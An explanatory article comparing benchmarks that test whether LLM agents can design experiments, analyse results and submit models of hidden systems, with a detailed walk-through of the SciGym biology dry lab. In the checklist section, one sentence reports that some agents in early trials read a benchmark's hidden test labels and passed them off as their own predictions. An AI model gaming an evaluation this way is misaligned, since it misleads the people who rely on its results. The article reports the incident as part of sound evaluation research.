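# Benchmarks that test whether LLM agents can carry out the full cycle of scientific experimentation

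## What counts as testing the full cycle

Full-cycle benchmarks test whether an AI agent can find out how something works by experimenting on it. An agent is a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) that acts in repeated steps through tools, such as by running code or requesting an experiment. It usually studies a simulation whose workings it cannot look at. Since 2024, some developers have claimed that language models can carry out research from start to finish. Older science tests cannot show whether that claim is true because they consist of questions with known answers.

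Diagnosing a faulty oven can involve the full cycle. Suppose a cook burns two cakes in a row and suspects that the oven runs hotter than its dial. The cook sets the dial to 180 °C, and an oven thermometer reads 200. The oven does run hot, but it could be 20 degrees too hot at every setting or about 11% too hot. To find out which, the cook sets the dial to 240, where the thermometer should read 260 if the error is fixed and about 267 if it is proportional. It reads 266, so the cook writes a rule on the oven door (real temperature = dial × 1.11). The cook can then check the rule at an untried setting, such as 120, where it predicts 133.

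Each part of the oven example has a counterpart in the benchmarks. The oven is the hidden system. "Set the dial to 240 and report the temperature" is an experiment request, an instruction in a fixed format that names the conditions to try. The benchmark returns data for each request. Heating an oven takes time and money, and benchmarks represent this constraint with a budget that limits the number of experiments the agent may request or their total price. The note on the door is the submitted model, which in a benchmark may be an equation, a network of chemical reactions or a program. The check at 120 gives a held-out prediction score. The harness, which is the software around the language model that supplies its prompt, tools, memory and limits, has no counterpart in the kitchen.

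The full cycle is forming a hypothesis, requesting an experiment, analysing its result, revising, and submitting a model. Most importantly, each result must be able to change the next request, as when the cook tried 240 because of what happened at 180.

### Tests that supply everything at the start

Most science tests for language models are static, meaning that they supply all the information at the start and the agent cannot produce new data. The purest cases are exams such as GPQA, which has 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that were meant to be "Google-proof". *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) reports that people with PhDs in other fields score around 34% even with free use of the web, while specialists reach 65–74%. Frontier models now exceed 90% on some evaluations of GPQA Diamond, the subset that experts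 answered correctly and other PhD holders did not. Models have taken longer to do well on Humanity's Last Exam, a wider set of expert-level questions. The best score on the full set was 8% when Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

These exams leave out nearly the whole cycle, because the model only answers questions and has no data to analyse and nothing to revise. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended data analysis, says that such tests establish "scientific literacy rather than research conduct". Abram adds that single-shot questions often fail to separate reasoning from retrieval, and that they reward guessing.

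Full-cycle scores are lower and more spread out. *Unsatz* (2026) tests agents on 80 hidden systems from 20 domains. GPT 6 Astra solved 48, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and none of the other seven agents solved more than 24. The differences among those seven could be noise. A 60% on *Unsatz* and a 90% on GPQA are not on a common scale, so the gap between them is not meaningful by itself. But even the best agent failed on 32 of the 80 systems, so the benchmark can at least distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones.

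A second family of static tests does supply data. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 102 tasks taken from 44 peer-reviewed papers in four disciplines. The agent receives an instruction and a dataset, sometimes with notes from an expert, and writes a Python program. One task is to train a model that predicts whether drugs are toxic, and the program passes if its predictions reach a set accuracy on drugs whose labels the testers withheld. The best agent tested in 2024 solved 32.4% of the tasks, given three attempts at each. *Fisher-R1* (2026) contains a newer, similar test called P-Bench, in which the agent picks a statistical test for a supplied dataset and returns a p-value and a decision, which are compared with an existing expert analysis. Both benchmarks cover only the analysis step, since they give the agent the question and the data.

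Equation-finding tests come closer, and they are easy to mistake for the real thing. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, assembled 239 problems. For 111 of them they took a textbook physics equation and solved it for a different variable, and for the other 128 they added an invented term to a known equation, such as an unfamiliar kind of saturation in a reaction rate. A method may call its language model 1,000 times per problem to propose an equation, see how well it fits, and propose another. That has a hypothesis, a result and a revision in it. What it lacks is the experiment request. If two equations agree at every point in the dataset, no amount of revising will separate them, and the agent has no way to ask for the point that would. This is the cook with a drawer full of readings, all taken at 180. (The best methods recovered 31.5% of the rearranged equations and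 28.1% of the invented ones. They ran on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, so the figures say little about current agents.)

*MineralExp* (2026), a benchmark on prospecting for minerals, tests how an agent plans experiments but leaves out their results. The agent reads a hypothesis, selects from 19 types of experiment, and writes down for each one what evidence to expect and what would count for or against the hypothesis. The instructions forbid the agent to make up results, and the benchmark doesn't provide any, so the agent never finds out whether it was wrong.

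The word "end-to-end" in a benchmark's name does not show that it tests the full cycle. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is subtitled "A Benchmark for End-to-End Autonomous Scientific Research". Its 40 tasks run from reading the literature to writing a report, and the strongest agent averages 21.5 points, where 50 would match the published paper. But each task supplies the raw data, so an agent can run any computation on them but cannot take new measurements.

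### Why separate tests of each step are not enough

There are good reasons to test the steps one by one. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent that cannot complete the individual tasks in a scientific workflow cannot automate the whole workflow, so one should test those tasks before making claims about automating it. A failure on a single step is also much easier to diagnose than a failure somewhere in a long run.

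An agent that fails any one step cannot carry out the full cycle, but an agent that passes every step separately may still be unable to. There is some evidence that agents can be good at some steps and weaker at others. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scored ten agents separately on updating beliefs, telling hypotheses apart, designing an experiment that discriminates between them, and predicting what an intervention will do. Stronger agents did well on all four. Weaker agents often managed the first two but were less reliable at turning them into usable designs and sharp predictions. Independent experts' annotations supported the finding about predictions better than the one about experiment design, so the finding about design is tentative.

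*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) found something similar with planted errors. The agent works through the logic of a published neuroscience paper by proposing studies and receiving results, some of which are false. When Cui showed models the false results in isolation and asked whether each was valid, many were right about half the time, which is chance. During the investigation, the share of false results that an agent flagged by asking to repeat the study could be even lower. The size of the drop is uncertain because answering a direct question is easier than raising a doubt unprompted, but it is still a reason to test agents on the steps in sequence.

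### A checklist

Six conditions separate a full-cycle test from its neighbours. The easiest way to see why each is there is to take it away.

1. The agent chooses the experiments. Otherwise the test is data analysis, and an agent that would never have thought of trying the oven at 240 scores the same as one that would.

2. The data depend on the choice. A benchmark can accept a proposed experiment and then return much the same result whatever the proposal was. InquiTree comes near this. Software compares the agent's study design with the designs in the source paper, and once the wording is close enough it shows the paper's own protocol and the paper's own result. After repeated misses a hint names the intended step outright. A careful design and a sloppy one on the same subject therefore produce identical data.

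3. Results arrive in time to change later choices. If the agent has to order all its experiments in one batch, the test still covers design and analysis, but revision drops out. Good recipes for a single batch exist that involve no hypothesis at all. One is Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the trials evenly over the range of every variable. *Beyond Accuracy* includes it as a baseline, next to a method that picks each trial in the light of earlier ones, and the stronger agents beat both.

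4. Experiments are limited. With unlimited trials an agent can sweep every setting and read off the answer. People do this too. Jansen, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *DiscoveryWorld*, a simulated world for laboratory tasks, watched human scientists who were stuck fall back on brute force, for example by trying every possible frequency for a crystal when they had not worked out the formula.

5. The agent hands in an explicit model or conclusion. Without one, getting the job done passes for understanding it. On one DiscoveryWorld task about which nutrients plants need, an agent grew the plants in three attempts out of five and scored zero on whether it had found the rule.

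6. The score compares that submission with something the agent could not see. This can fail in two ways. The answer may be within reach: Chen and colleagues noticed in early trials that some agents opened the test file and reported its labels as their own predictions. Or there may be no fixed answer at all. TruthInsightBench drops it deliberately, so as to give credit for findings that the source study never made, and a language model rates the evidence behind each claim on 29 items instead. That rewards good practice, but a well-supported claim can still be false. Four agent harnesses running on one language model came out between 58.4 and 60.3 points out of 100, too close to rank.

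A benchmark can meet all six conditions on the checklist and still not require an agent to experiment, if the language model has read about the hidden system and can answer from memory. The usual check is a no-experiment baseline, a method that submits an answer without requesting any measurements. In *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran one on SciGym, their simulated biology laboratory, and all six models they tested did better with experiments than without.

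The table applies the checklist to seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Agent chooses experiments | Data depend on choice | Results can change later choices | Experiments limited | Explicit model or conclusion | Hidden standard for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, per Abram | No | No | No | No experiments | An answer | Yes |
| ScienceAgentBench, Chen and colleagues | No | No | No | No experiments | A program and its output | Yes |
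| LLM-SRBench, Shojaee and colleagues | No | No | No | No experiments | An equation | Yes |
| *ResearchClawBench* | Only computations on supplied data | No new measurements | No new measurements | No new measurements | A report | Yes, an unseen paper |
| *MineralExp* | Yes, on paper | No data returned | No | No data returned | A plan | A language model judges the plan |
| DiscoveryWorld, Jansen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | By steps: 100 or 1,000 | Partly: read from the agent's notes | Yes |
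| SciGym, Duan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | By turns: 20 | A reaction network | Yes |

DiscoveryWorld and SciGym both cap the number of actions without treating experiments separately, so walking across a room or debugging code counts toward the same limit as taking a measurement.

### DiscoveryWorld

Jansen and colleagues built DiscoveryWorld because experiments in a real laboratory cost too much to use as a routine test. It simulates a settlement on a fictional Planet X, laid out as a grid of 32 by 32 tiles, which the agent perceives mainly as text. The agent has 14 kinds of action, including moving, picking things up, opening doors, talking to colonists and pointing instruments at objects. Agents also get two teleport commands because they are bad at navigating.

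There are eight themes. In some, the agent looks for a pattern in measurements to work out which animal species has protein levels unlike the others, or which of four radioisotopes can date artefacts. Others involve mixing chemicals to remove rust, finding out why colonists fall ill after eating local food, working out a rocket's orbital velocity, and translating an unknown language. Each theme comes at three levels of difficulty, with five versions at each level that have different values and solutions, for a total of 120 tasks.

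In the Reactor Lab theme, for example, the agent has to tune a reactor to the resonance frequency of several crystals. The frequency depends on one of five measurable properties, such as density or temperature, and the agent does not know which. At normal difficulty, it gets two crystals with known frequencies and two without, and the relationship is linear. With two known crystals, the agent can fit a line to any property on which they differ, so it presumably has to try a predicted frequency in the reactor to learn whether it picked the right property. At the hardest level, the relationship is quadratic and there are three known crystals, which leaves the same ambiguity.

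Each run gets three scores. Task completion is a yes-or-no score for whether the agent achieved the goal, such as starting the reactor. The process score gives partial credit for relevant actions, such as examining every crystal with the instrument that matters. The knowledge score is based on short questions about what the agent found out. For one Reactor Lab task, the questions are whether the agent clearly stated that frequency depends on the densitometer reading and whether it stated that frequency = 96 × reading + 102. GPT-4o, then a leading model, answers them from the agent's notes.

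Jansen and colleagues tested three agents, all running on GPT-4o. ReAct alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. Plan+Execute writes a plan one step at a time and carries out each step separately. Hypothesizer keeps a list of hypotheses and measurements and updates it after every action. For comparison, they recruited 11 scientists with a master's degree or doctorate, who had up to an hour per task and did only the normal and hard levels.

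| | Completion: easy | Completion: normal | Completion: hard | Knowledge: easy | Knowledge: normal | Knowledge: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38% | 18% | 18% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Plan+Execute | 18% | 18% | 15% | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Hypothesizer | 28% | 23% | 8% | 34% | 19% | 8% |

The scientists completed 66% of their tasks and scored 55% on knowledge. Their results varied widely by task. Everyone solved the normal plant task, but only about one in nine finished the hardest versions of the illness and rocket tasks. The scientists had some advantage over the agents because they could carry experience from one task to the next, while the agents started each task fresh. That advantage would not fully explain the gap between 66% and the agents' completion rate of about 20%.

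It is less clear which skills the agents lacked. Jansen and colleagues also ran ten "unit tests" of everyday skills, such as carrying an object to a container. ReAct completed 60% of these on average, and they conclude that agents had many of the component skills but could not yet combine them into a discovery. But ReAct found a specified room in a house only one time in five, and got through a maze of doors just as rarely, so it may have failed the Reactor Lab for reasons that have little to do with science. None of the three agents ever started the reactor, at any difficulty, although ReAct sometimes stated part of the law. A setting with rooms and doors makes a test more lifelike, but the score then also depends on navigation and other everyday skills.

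The process score can also be misleading, because an agent can collect most of the points by picking up every object and pointing every instrument at it. ReAct's process score was 0.59 on easy tasks and 0.63 on hard ones, while its knowledge score fell from 25% to 10%.

These agent figures are all out of date. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included ten DiscoveryWorld cases in a larger collection of tasks for robots and planners. OpenAI's Astra completed all ten, Anthropic's Fable seven, Gemini 4 Argon six and Claude Opus 5.5 three. These results aren't comparable to the 2024 averages because they cover only ten cases, with one attempt at each and no knowledge score, and a difference of one case between models means nothing. But they make it very unlikely that a current agent would score as low as 18%.

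### Which benchmark was first

Jansen and colleagues presented DiscoveryWorld as the first virtual environment for testing whether an agent can perform "complete cycles of novel scientific discovery". A year later, Duan and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, SciGym was the first benchmark to evaluate language models on "the full cycle of scientific experimentation". They did not count DiscoveryWorld because, they wrote, it covers protein outlier detection and chemical optimisation "in a fixed, observed dataset" and never requires the agent to discover an underlying mechanism, since "it only asks the agent to reproduce the observed data".

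DiscoveryWorld's documentation does not support this complaint. The two examples correspond to two of its eight themes, protein and chemistry. The complaint has some force in the protein theme, where each animal's protein levels are fixed and the knowledge question tests only whether the agent noticed which species is the outlier. Even there, the agent has to take the measurements. In the chemistry theme, the data depend on what the agent does. When it dips a rusty object in a solution it has mixed, the amount of rust that comes off depends on how close the mixture is to the right one. Some points in other themes require more than reproducing data. The Reactor Lab scorecard includes a question about the law itself, with its coefficients, and at the hardest level of the plant theme the agent has to infer logical rules, for instance that a plant needs one nutrient or another but not both.

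A narrower version of the complaint still holds. DiscoveryWorld's mechanisms are small, typically a line, a curve or a short rule. More importantly, the agent doesn't have to submit a model. A grader looks for the right sentence in the agent's notes, which for ReAct are all of its thoughts joined together. A SciGym agent has to submit a network of biochemical reactions in a format that software can run, so the scorer can simulate it and compare its behaviour with the true system's. This is a stricter form of the fifth condition on the checklist, and it makes held-out prediction scores possible.

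Cui surveys 13 earlier benchmarks and checks which of four research stages each one covers: proposing a topic, designing a study, executing it and analysing the result. Only DiscoveryWorld covers all four. EXP-Bench, whose experiments are computer programs, covers the last two. The survey does not include SciGym. Cui's reservation about DiscoveryWorld is that its settings are basic and its tools abstract compared with real research.

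The idea predates 2024. Jansen and colleagues cite two earlier environments for hypothesis search: Alchemy, a video game about finding which potions turn a stone into a more valuable one, and IVRE, in which players run trials to find out which blocks are "blickets". They set these apart as exercises in systematic search, which is only part of the process. BoxingGym, which let language models choose experiments on simulated systems, also came out before SciGym. So SciGym's claim to be the first to test the full cycle does not hold in its general form. Elsewhere in the SciGym paper, Duan and colleagues claim more carefully that no earlier end-to-end test had effectively challenged language models with open-ended biological discovery through experimental perturbations. DiscoveryWorld does not contradict this.

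## One task from start to finish: the SciGym simulated biology laboratory

In SciGym, an agent runs simulated experiments on a set of molecules to work out which biochemical reactions connect them. Duan and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2025. They call it a "dry lab" because software produces the data that a biologist would otherwise get from test tubes. They explain the format with an enzyme that turns one molecule into another, a system small enough that a reader can follow a whole task by hand.

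### The hidden system

The enzyme system has four kinds of molecule, which biologists call species. An enzyme (E) binds to another molecule, the substrate (S), and the two form a complex (ES). The complex can fall apart again, or it can release the enzyme unchanged along with a product (P). That makes two reactions:

- Binding: E + S ⇌ ES
- Catalysis: ES → E + P

Three constants set the speeds: $k_{on}$ for binding, $k_{off}$ for the complex falling apart, and $k_{cat}$ for catalysis. Square brackets stand for concentrations, and the rate equations are:

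$$\frac{d[E]}{dt} = -k_{on}[E][S] + k_{off}[ES] + k_{cat}[ES]$$

$$\frac{d[S]}{dt} = -k_{on}[E][S] + k_{off}[ES]$$

$$\frac{d[ES]}{dt} = k_{on}[E][S] - k_{off}[ES] - k_{cat}[ES]$$

$$\frac{d[P]}{dt} = k_{cat}[ES]$$

Each equation adds the processes that make a species and subtracts those that use it up. The example file of Duan and colleagues starts with 0.5 micromolar (µM, a unit of concentration) of enzyme, 1 µM of substrate, and no complex or product. In these units $k_{on}$ is 1, $k_{off}$ is 0.2 and $k_{cat}$ is 0.1. So binding at first uses up substrate at 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 µM per second, while catalysis can't begin until some complex has formed. After ten seconds about 30% of the substrate has become product.

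### What the agent receives

The system comes as a file in Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML), a standard format for such models. To turn it into a task, software deletes both reactions and everything that refers to them. It also deletes the three constants, because only the reactions used them. It then removes notes, dates and authors' names, shuffles the order of the parts, and replaces each identifier with a random four-character code. The agent receives the four species, their starting amounts, the volume that contains them, and the units.

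The scrambling leaves some clues to the missing reactions. It keeps any proper names a file gives its species, so that the agent can still tell what the molecules are. An agent that sees "glucose" and "hexokinase" can guess at a reaction from textbook biochemistry. The units can also be a clue. The enzyme file defines the unit "litres per mole per second", which is used for the rate constant of a reaction between two molecules, so an agent could infer before measuring anything that at least one missing reaction depends on two concentrations.

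The agent then has up to 20 turns. In each turn, it writes down its reasoning and may run Python code, request one experiment, or do both. This limits it to about 19 experiments before it submits.

The agent can make two kinds of request. "Observe" runs the system with its default starting amounts. The other changes the starting concentration of one or more species, which the agent lists with their new values in a short block of structured text. The benchmark simulates the altered system and returns a table of every species' concentration over time. All the tables stay available in Python, where the agent can test a hypothesis by simulating its own draft model and comparing the curves with the data.

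### What each starting amount can reveal

The rate equations show what an agent would see on the enzyme task if it changed each starting amount in turn.

| Starting amounts | Result | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Default (E 0.5, S 1) | E + ES stays at 0.5, and S + ES + P stays at 1 | ES contains one E and one S, and P comes from S |
| E doubled to 1 | S starts to fall at 1 µM per second instead of 0.5 | Binding speed is proportional to E |
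| E set to 0 | Nothing happens | S cannot become P without the enzyme |
| S raised to 10, then to 20 | P soon forms at about 0.048, then 0.049 µM per second | Nearly all the enzyme is busy, so more substrate barely helps |
| Only ES, at 1 | S appears at 0.2 and P at 0.1 µM per second from the first moment | $k_{off}$ is 0.2, $k_{cat}$ is 0.1, and P comes directly from ES |
| P raised to 1, the rest at default | The other three curves do not change | P neither slows the enzyme nor turns back into S |

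The run that starts with only ES is the most useful because it lets the agent rule out the idea that substrate turns directly into product while enzyme and substrate bind in a separate side reaction. The constant totals in the default run fit that idea as well as they fit the true mechanism. But if the idea were right, a run that began with only the complex would form no product at first, because it would contain no substrate. Product forms from the start, at 0.1 µM per second.

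A biochemist could not do this experiment so easily, because half of the pure complex would be gone in about four seconds. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the starting concentrations an agent can request may be impossible to set up in a real laboratory.

In this case the agent could also manage with fewer experiments. The data have no noise and include every species, so it could plot the rate at which P forms against the amount of ES in the default run. The result would be a straight line with a slope of 0.1, which gives most of the catalysis reaction. On a system this small, careful analysis can replace much of the experimental design.

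### A correct submission

The agent submits the file it was given with the missing reactions written back in. For the enzyme, a fully correct submission contains the following, where $v$ is the volume:

| | Binding | Catalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Reactants | E, S | ES |
| Products | ES | E, P |
| Modifiers | None | None |
| Rate law | $v(k_{on}[E][S] - k_{off}[ES])$ | $v\,k_{cat}[ES]$ |
| Constants | $k_{on}$ = 1, $k_{off}$ = 0.2 | $k_{cat}$ = 0.1 |

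A modifier is a species that changes the speed of a reaction but is neither made nor used up by it. The enzyme system has no modifiers, but many other systems do. If the submitted file does not run, the agent gets three more turns to fix it. If it still does not run, the scorer uses the incomplete file from the start of the task instead.

### The three scores

Suppose an agent submits three reactions for the enzyme: E + S ⇌ ES, ES → P, and S → P. The binding reaction is right. ES → P is nearly right but leaves out the enzyme released with the product, and S → P doesn't occur.

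The reaction matching score counts a submitted reaction as correct if it has exactly the same reactants and products as a true one. Here one of the three submitted reactions is correct, so precision is 1/3. The agent found one of the two true reactions, so recall is 1/2. The F1 score combines them:

$$F1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 2 \cdot \frac{1/3 \cdot 1/2}{1/3 + 1/2} = 0.4$$

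A stricter version also requires the modifiers to match.

The network topology score is more forgiving. It draws an arrow from each reactant to each product, counts repeated arrows once, and compares the two sets of arrows. The true system has four: E→ES, S→ES, ES→E and ES→P. The submission also has four: E→ES, S→ES, ES→P and S→P. Three of them agree, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. The agent gets credit for ES→P here, although the same reaction earned nothing under reaction matching. (The appendix defines arrows only between reactants and products, but the published results also cover links to modifiers, so the scorer must count those in some way that the definition leaves out.)

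The simulation trajectory error ignores the reactions and compares behaviour. The scorer simulates the true and submitted systems and compares each species at $N$ points in time, where $y_i$ is the true value and $\hat{y}_i$ the submitted model's:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{|y_i| + |\hat{y}_i|}$$

It then averages over the species. An error of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose the true amounts of product at three moments are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the submitted model gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The three terms are 0, 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.2/1.0 = 0.2, which average to 0.133. If the model predicts the other three species perfectly, the error for the whole system is only 0.033. Because the measure is relative, predicting 0.003 when the true value is 0.001 contributes an error of 0.5, even if such a small amount of substrate hardly matters.

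None of the scores compares the rate laws directly. A bad rate law shows up only through the curves it produces.

Reaction matching can also penalise a correct answer. An agent might write the reversible binding reaction as two one-way reactions, E + S → ES and ES → E + S. The equations are identical, so the trajectory error is zero. But by the published definition the backward reaction matches nothing, so precision drops to 2/3 and F1 to 0.8. The agent can't know this, because Duan and colleagues withhold the exact metrics to keep the task open-ended. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026), a set of 27 families of simulated experiments, instead shows the agent the complete scoring rule at every step.

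The scores often disagree on real systems too. On system 68 in the source collection, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a trajectory error of 0.0002 and GPT-4.1 had 0.0005, which is close to perfect, but none of the six models that Duan and colleagues tested recovered any true reactions. On system 159, by contrast, GPT-4.1 mini recovered two thirds of the reactions, modifiers included, but had a trajectory error of 0.999, presumably because its rate laws or constants were far off. Anyone who quotes a SciGym result therefore needs to say which score it is.

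### From 1,096 published models to 137 tasks

The hidden systems come from BioModels, a public collection of models from published papers on topics such as metabolism, cell signalling and the spread of disease. Duan and colleagues started with the 1,096 models that curators had checked by hand and removed 746 of them:

- 422 contained rules, which are extra equations that can give away the deleted reactions.
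- 145 contained events, which are sudden changes that happen when some condition holds. Agents often got stuck trying to trigger them.
- 106 had no reactions, and 5 had no species.
- 49 did not load in the standard software, and 19 did not simulate.

That leaves 350 models. Just over half of the original collection contains rules or events, so excluding those models means the benchmark's systems tend to have simpler mechanisms than biologists' models usually do.

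For 204 of the remaining models, the simulation file was an automatic template that set the simulation's length to ten seconds, which is too short for some systems to do much of interest. Duan and colleagues therefore ran each system until it settled down or reached 10,000 seconds, and used the result to set the length of the agent's experiments.

SciGym divides its 350 systems into 137 small ones, with fewer than 10 reactions each, and 213 large ones, with up to 400. The researchers tested agents only on the small systems because they lacked the computing power to test the large ones.

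### Results from 2025

| Model | Trajectory error (lower is better) | Reaction F1 | Reaction F1, ignoring modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

These are averages over the 137 small systems. If a model's every prediction were off by a factor of about 1.9, its trajectory error would be 0.32. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all three measures, but its lead in strict reaction F1 is about 0.01, which is too small to mean much. Each company's larger model beat its smaller one. Duan and colleagues describe the smaller Gemini model as the best of the small models. It had the lowest trajectory error of that group, but GPT-4.1 mini had slightly better reaction scores.

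All of these models are several generations old, and no SciGym scores are known for any newer model. The project page, *SCIGYM*, still listed only these six in December 2025. Current agents would probably do much better, judging by how far scores on DiscoveryWorld have risen since 2024.

Agents that ran experiments did better than the no-experiment baseline on both trajectory error and reaction scores. The baseline also lacked the Python tools and allowed only three rounds of debugging, but the experiments probably explain most of the gain, because the tools have little to analyse without data. The comparison doesn't show whether the agents' choice of experiments mattered, since an agent that ran only the default "observe" experiment would also have had data. A second baseline with the tools and the default run, but no other experiments, would test this.

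Every model's trajectory error rose with the number of reactions in the system. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, it rose from about 0.1 on systems with two reactions to 0.55 on systems with around ten. The large set has systems with up to 400 reactions, so these agents would presumably have failed on most of it.

**Agents found almost none of the links involving modifiers.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the six models at this, found 44% of the true links between reactants and products, but only 4% of those between reactants and modifiers and 9% between modifiers and products. GPT-4.1 found no modifier links.

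A second example from Duan and colleagues shows why modifiers are difficult. Species S1 turns into S2 at a speed of 0.1 × [S1] × [M], where M is a modifier. The default run starts with 10 units of S1 and 5 of M. M stays at 5, so S1 falls at a speed of 0.5 × [S1]. An agent that ignores M and submits S1 → S2 with a constant of 0.5 gets a trajectory error of zero on this run and full marks for reaction matching without modifiers.

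To find the mistake, the agent has to change M, even though M appears to do nothing. With M doubled to 10, S1 falls twice as fast, and 1.4 units are left at time 2, while the agent's model predicts 3.7. Unlike in the enzyme task, analyzing the default run cannot reveal the mistake. Identifying modifiers is therefore the part of SciGym that comes closest to testing whether an agent designs good experiments, and it is also the part where the agents did worst.

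On system 84, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's published F1 was 0.67 without modifiers and 0.17 with them. These scores imply that it submitted four reactions for a system that has eight. All four had the right reactants and products, but only one had the right modifiers.

However, the low scores on modifiers may partly reflect differences in notation. Many biologists leave out the enzyme–substrate complex and write S → P with the enzyme as a modifier, while others write out both steps, as in the enzyme example. The species list usually gives a hint, since it includes a complex only if the original author did. But an agent that picks the wrong style scores zero on the reaction even if it has understood the biology.

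**The submitted models did worse under new starting conditions.** Duan and colleagues added random variation to the starting concentrations and simulated the true and submitted systems again. The error grew with the amount of variation for all six LLMs. A submitted model with the right reactions and constants would have had no error at any level of variation. They conclude that the agents had to some degree fitted the data they collected and missed the mechanism behind them, as the agent that never touched M did.

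**A stronger type of experiment helped only a little.** In a side test, the two Gemini models could also "knock out" a species, removing it and every reaction it takes part in. Gemini 2.5 Pro's strict reaction F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.19, and its trajectory error fell from 0.32 to 0.30. Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered somewhat more reactions, but its trajectory error rose slightly. This suggests that a lack of experimental tools was not the models' main limitation.

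### Limits of the simulated laboratory

Duan and colleagues list several ways in which SciGym is easier than real biology. Each experiment gives many noise-free readings of every species. A biochemist studying the enzyme might be able to measure only substrate and product and would have to infer that a complex exists, whereas SciGym lists the complex from the start. The systems are also simplified versions of the biology they represent, so a good score may not carry over to a real laboratory.

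Agents in *Beyond Accuracy* also choose starting amounts for catalytic reactions much like the enzyme's, but they get only five experiments, each of which returns just six noisy readings of substrate and product. Other parts of the task are easier. The agent gets a list of 20 candidate mechanisms, and software fits all of them to the data after each experiment. The accuracy score then depends on whether the true mechanism fits best. The task therefore tests the choice of experiments more directly than SciGym, which also tests whether an agent can build a model from nothing.

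In SciGym's main tests, agents can perturb the system only by changing starting concentrations. Duan and colleagues chose this perturbation because it is common and fairly cheap in real research, and they argue that a well-planned series of such changes reveals a lot about a system. They do not guarantee that it reveals everything, and for some systems it can't. The experiment manual forbids agents to change any species that the file declares constant. If M were constant in the modifier example, no permitted experiment could distinguish a speed of 0.1 × [S1] × [M] from one of 0.5 × [S1]. The agent would have to guess whether M affects the reaction, perhaps from its name, and would lose points on the strict reaction score if it guessed wrong.

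Duan and colleagues defend this on the grounds that real biologists often have limited tools too. That is true, but a biologist can report that the question is still open, whereas a SciGym agent has to submit one model. In *LLM-IDEA*, Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026) warn that an agent may stop making progress either because it isn't capable enough or because the data can't settle the question, in which case more experiments of the same kind cannot help. They gave an agent a tool that computes which is the case. On a simulated two-body system where the answer could be found, the agent reached their threshold for discovery in all eight runs, compared with one in eight without the tool.

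A benchmark can also deal with this before testing any agent. Lorup discards every generated system in which the allowed experiments cannot make the required distinctions, then checks that a scripted solver can succeed on at least 75% of a sample at each difficulty level. SciGym has no such filter, so the highest score an agent could earn through experiments on its 137 small systems is unknown and may be well below 1.

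## Choosing a hidden system that the agent cannot already know

Language models learn from a huge amount of scientific text, so an agent may know the answer to a task before it requests an experiment. If the hidden system is a spring, the agent can submit Hooke's law (force = constant × stretch) without taking any measurements. It would get a high score that doesn't show whether it can experiment.

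Rearranging a known law gives little protection against recall. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on the 111 rearranged textbook equations in LLM-SRBench, giving it their descriptions but none of the data. It got 39 (35%) right, more than the best method in the original test got with the data. GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the older models in the original test, scores about 2% without data. A benchmark can therefore be safe from recall when it comes out, but two years later newer models may be able to recall many of its answers.

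A baseline in which the agent runs no experiments measures how much of the task it can solve from prior knowledge. To prevent the agent from relying on that knowledge, designers have to change what they hide, and every way of doing so makes the task less like real research in some respect.

| Remedy | What memory can still supply | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the names of the quantities | The whole law, once the data make it recognisable | Scientists usually know what they are measuring |
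| Use laws published after the model's training | Related theory | Small, but the protection ends with the next model |
| Alter a known law | The relevant variables and a first guess at the formula | Some altered laws break principles that hold throughout physics |
| Add new terms to a published formula | The published part | Fairly small, though a simulator has to supply the data |
| Invent a world | General mathematical habits | Knowledge of the field, which real scientists rely on, is useless |

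### Hiding the names

Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PhysGym*, built 97 tasks from written physics problems. In each task, an unknown equation links several inputs to one output. The agent chooses values for the inputs, receives the output, and has up to 100 experiments in which to find the equation. PhysGym can present the same task at four levels of prior information:

- Level 1 gives the full text of the problem, a description of each variable, and ordinary names such as *m* for mass.
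- Level 2 removes the text of the problem.
- Level 3 also replaces the descriptions with meaningless ones.
- Level 4 also renames the variables var_1, var_2 and so on.

| Tasks solved | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 49% | 36% | 31% |
| o4-mini | 63% | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 21% | 22% | 12% |

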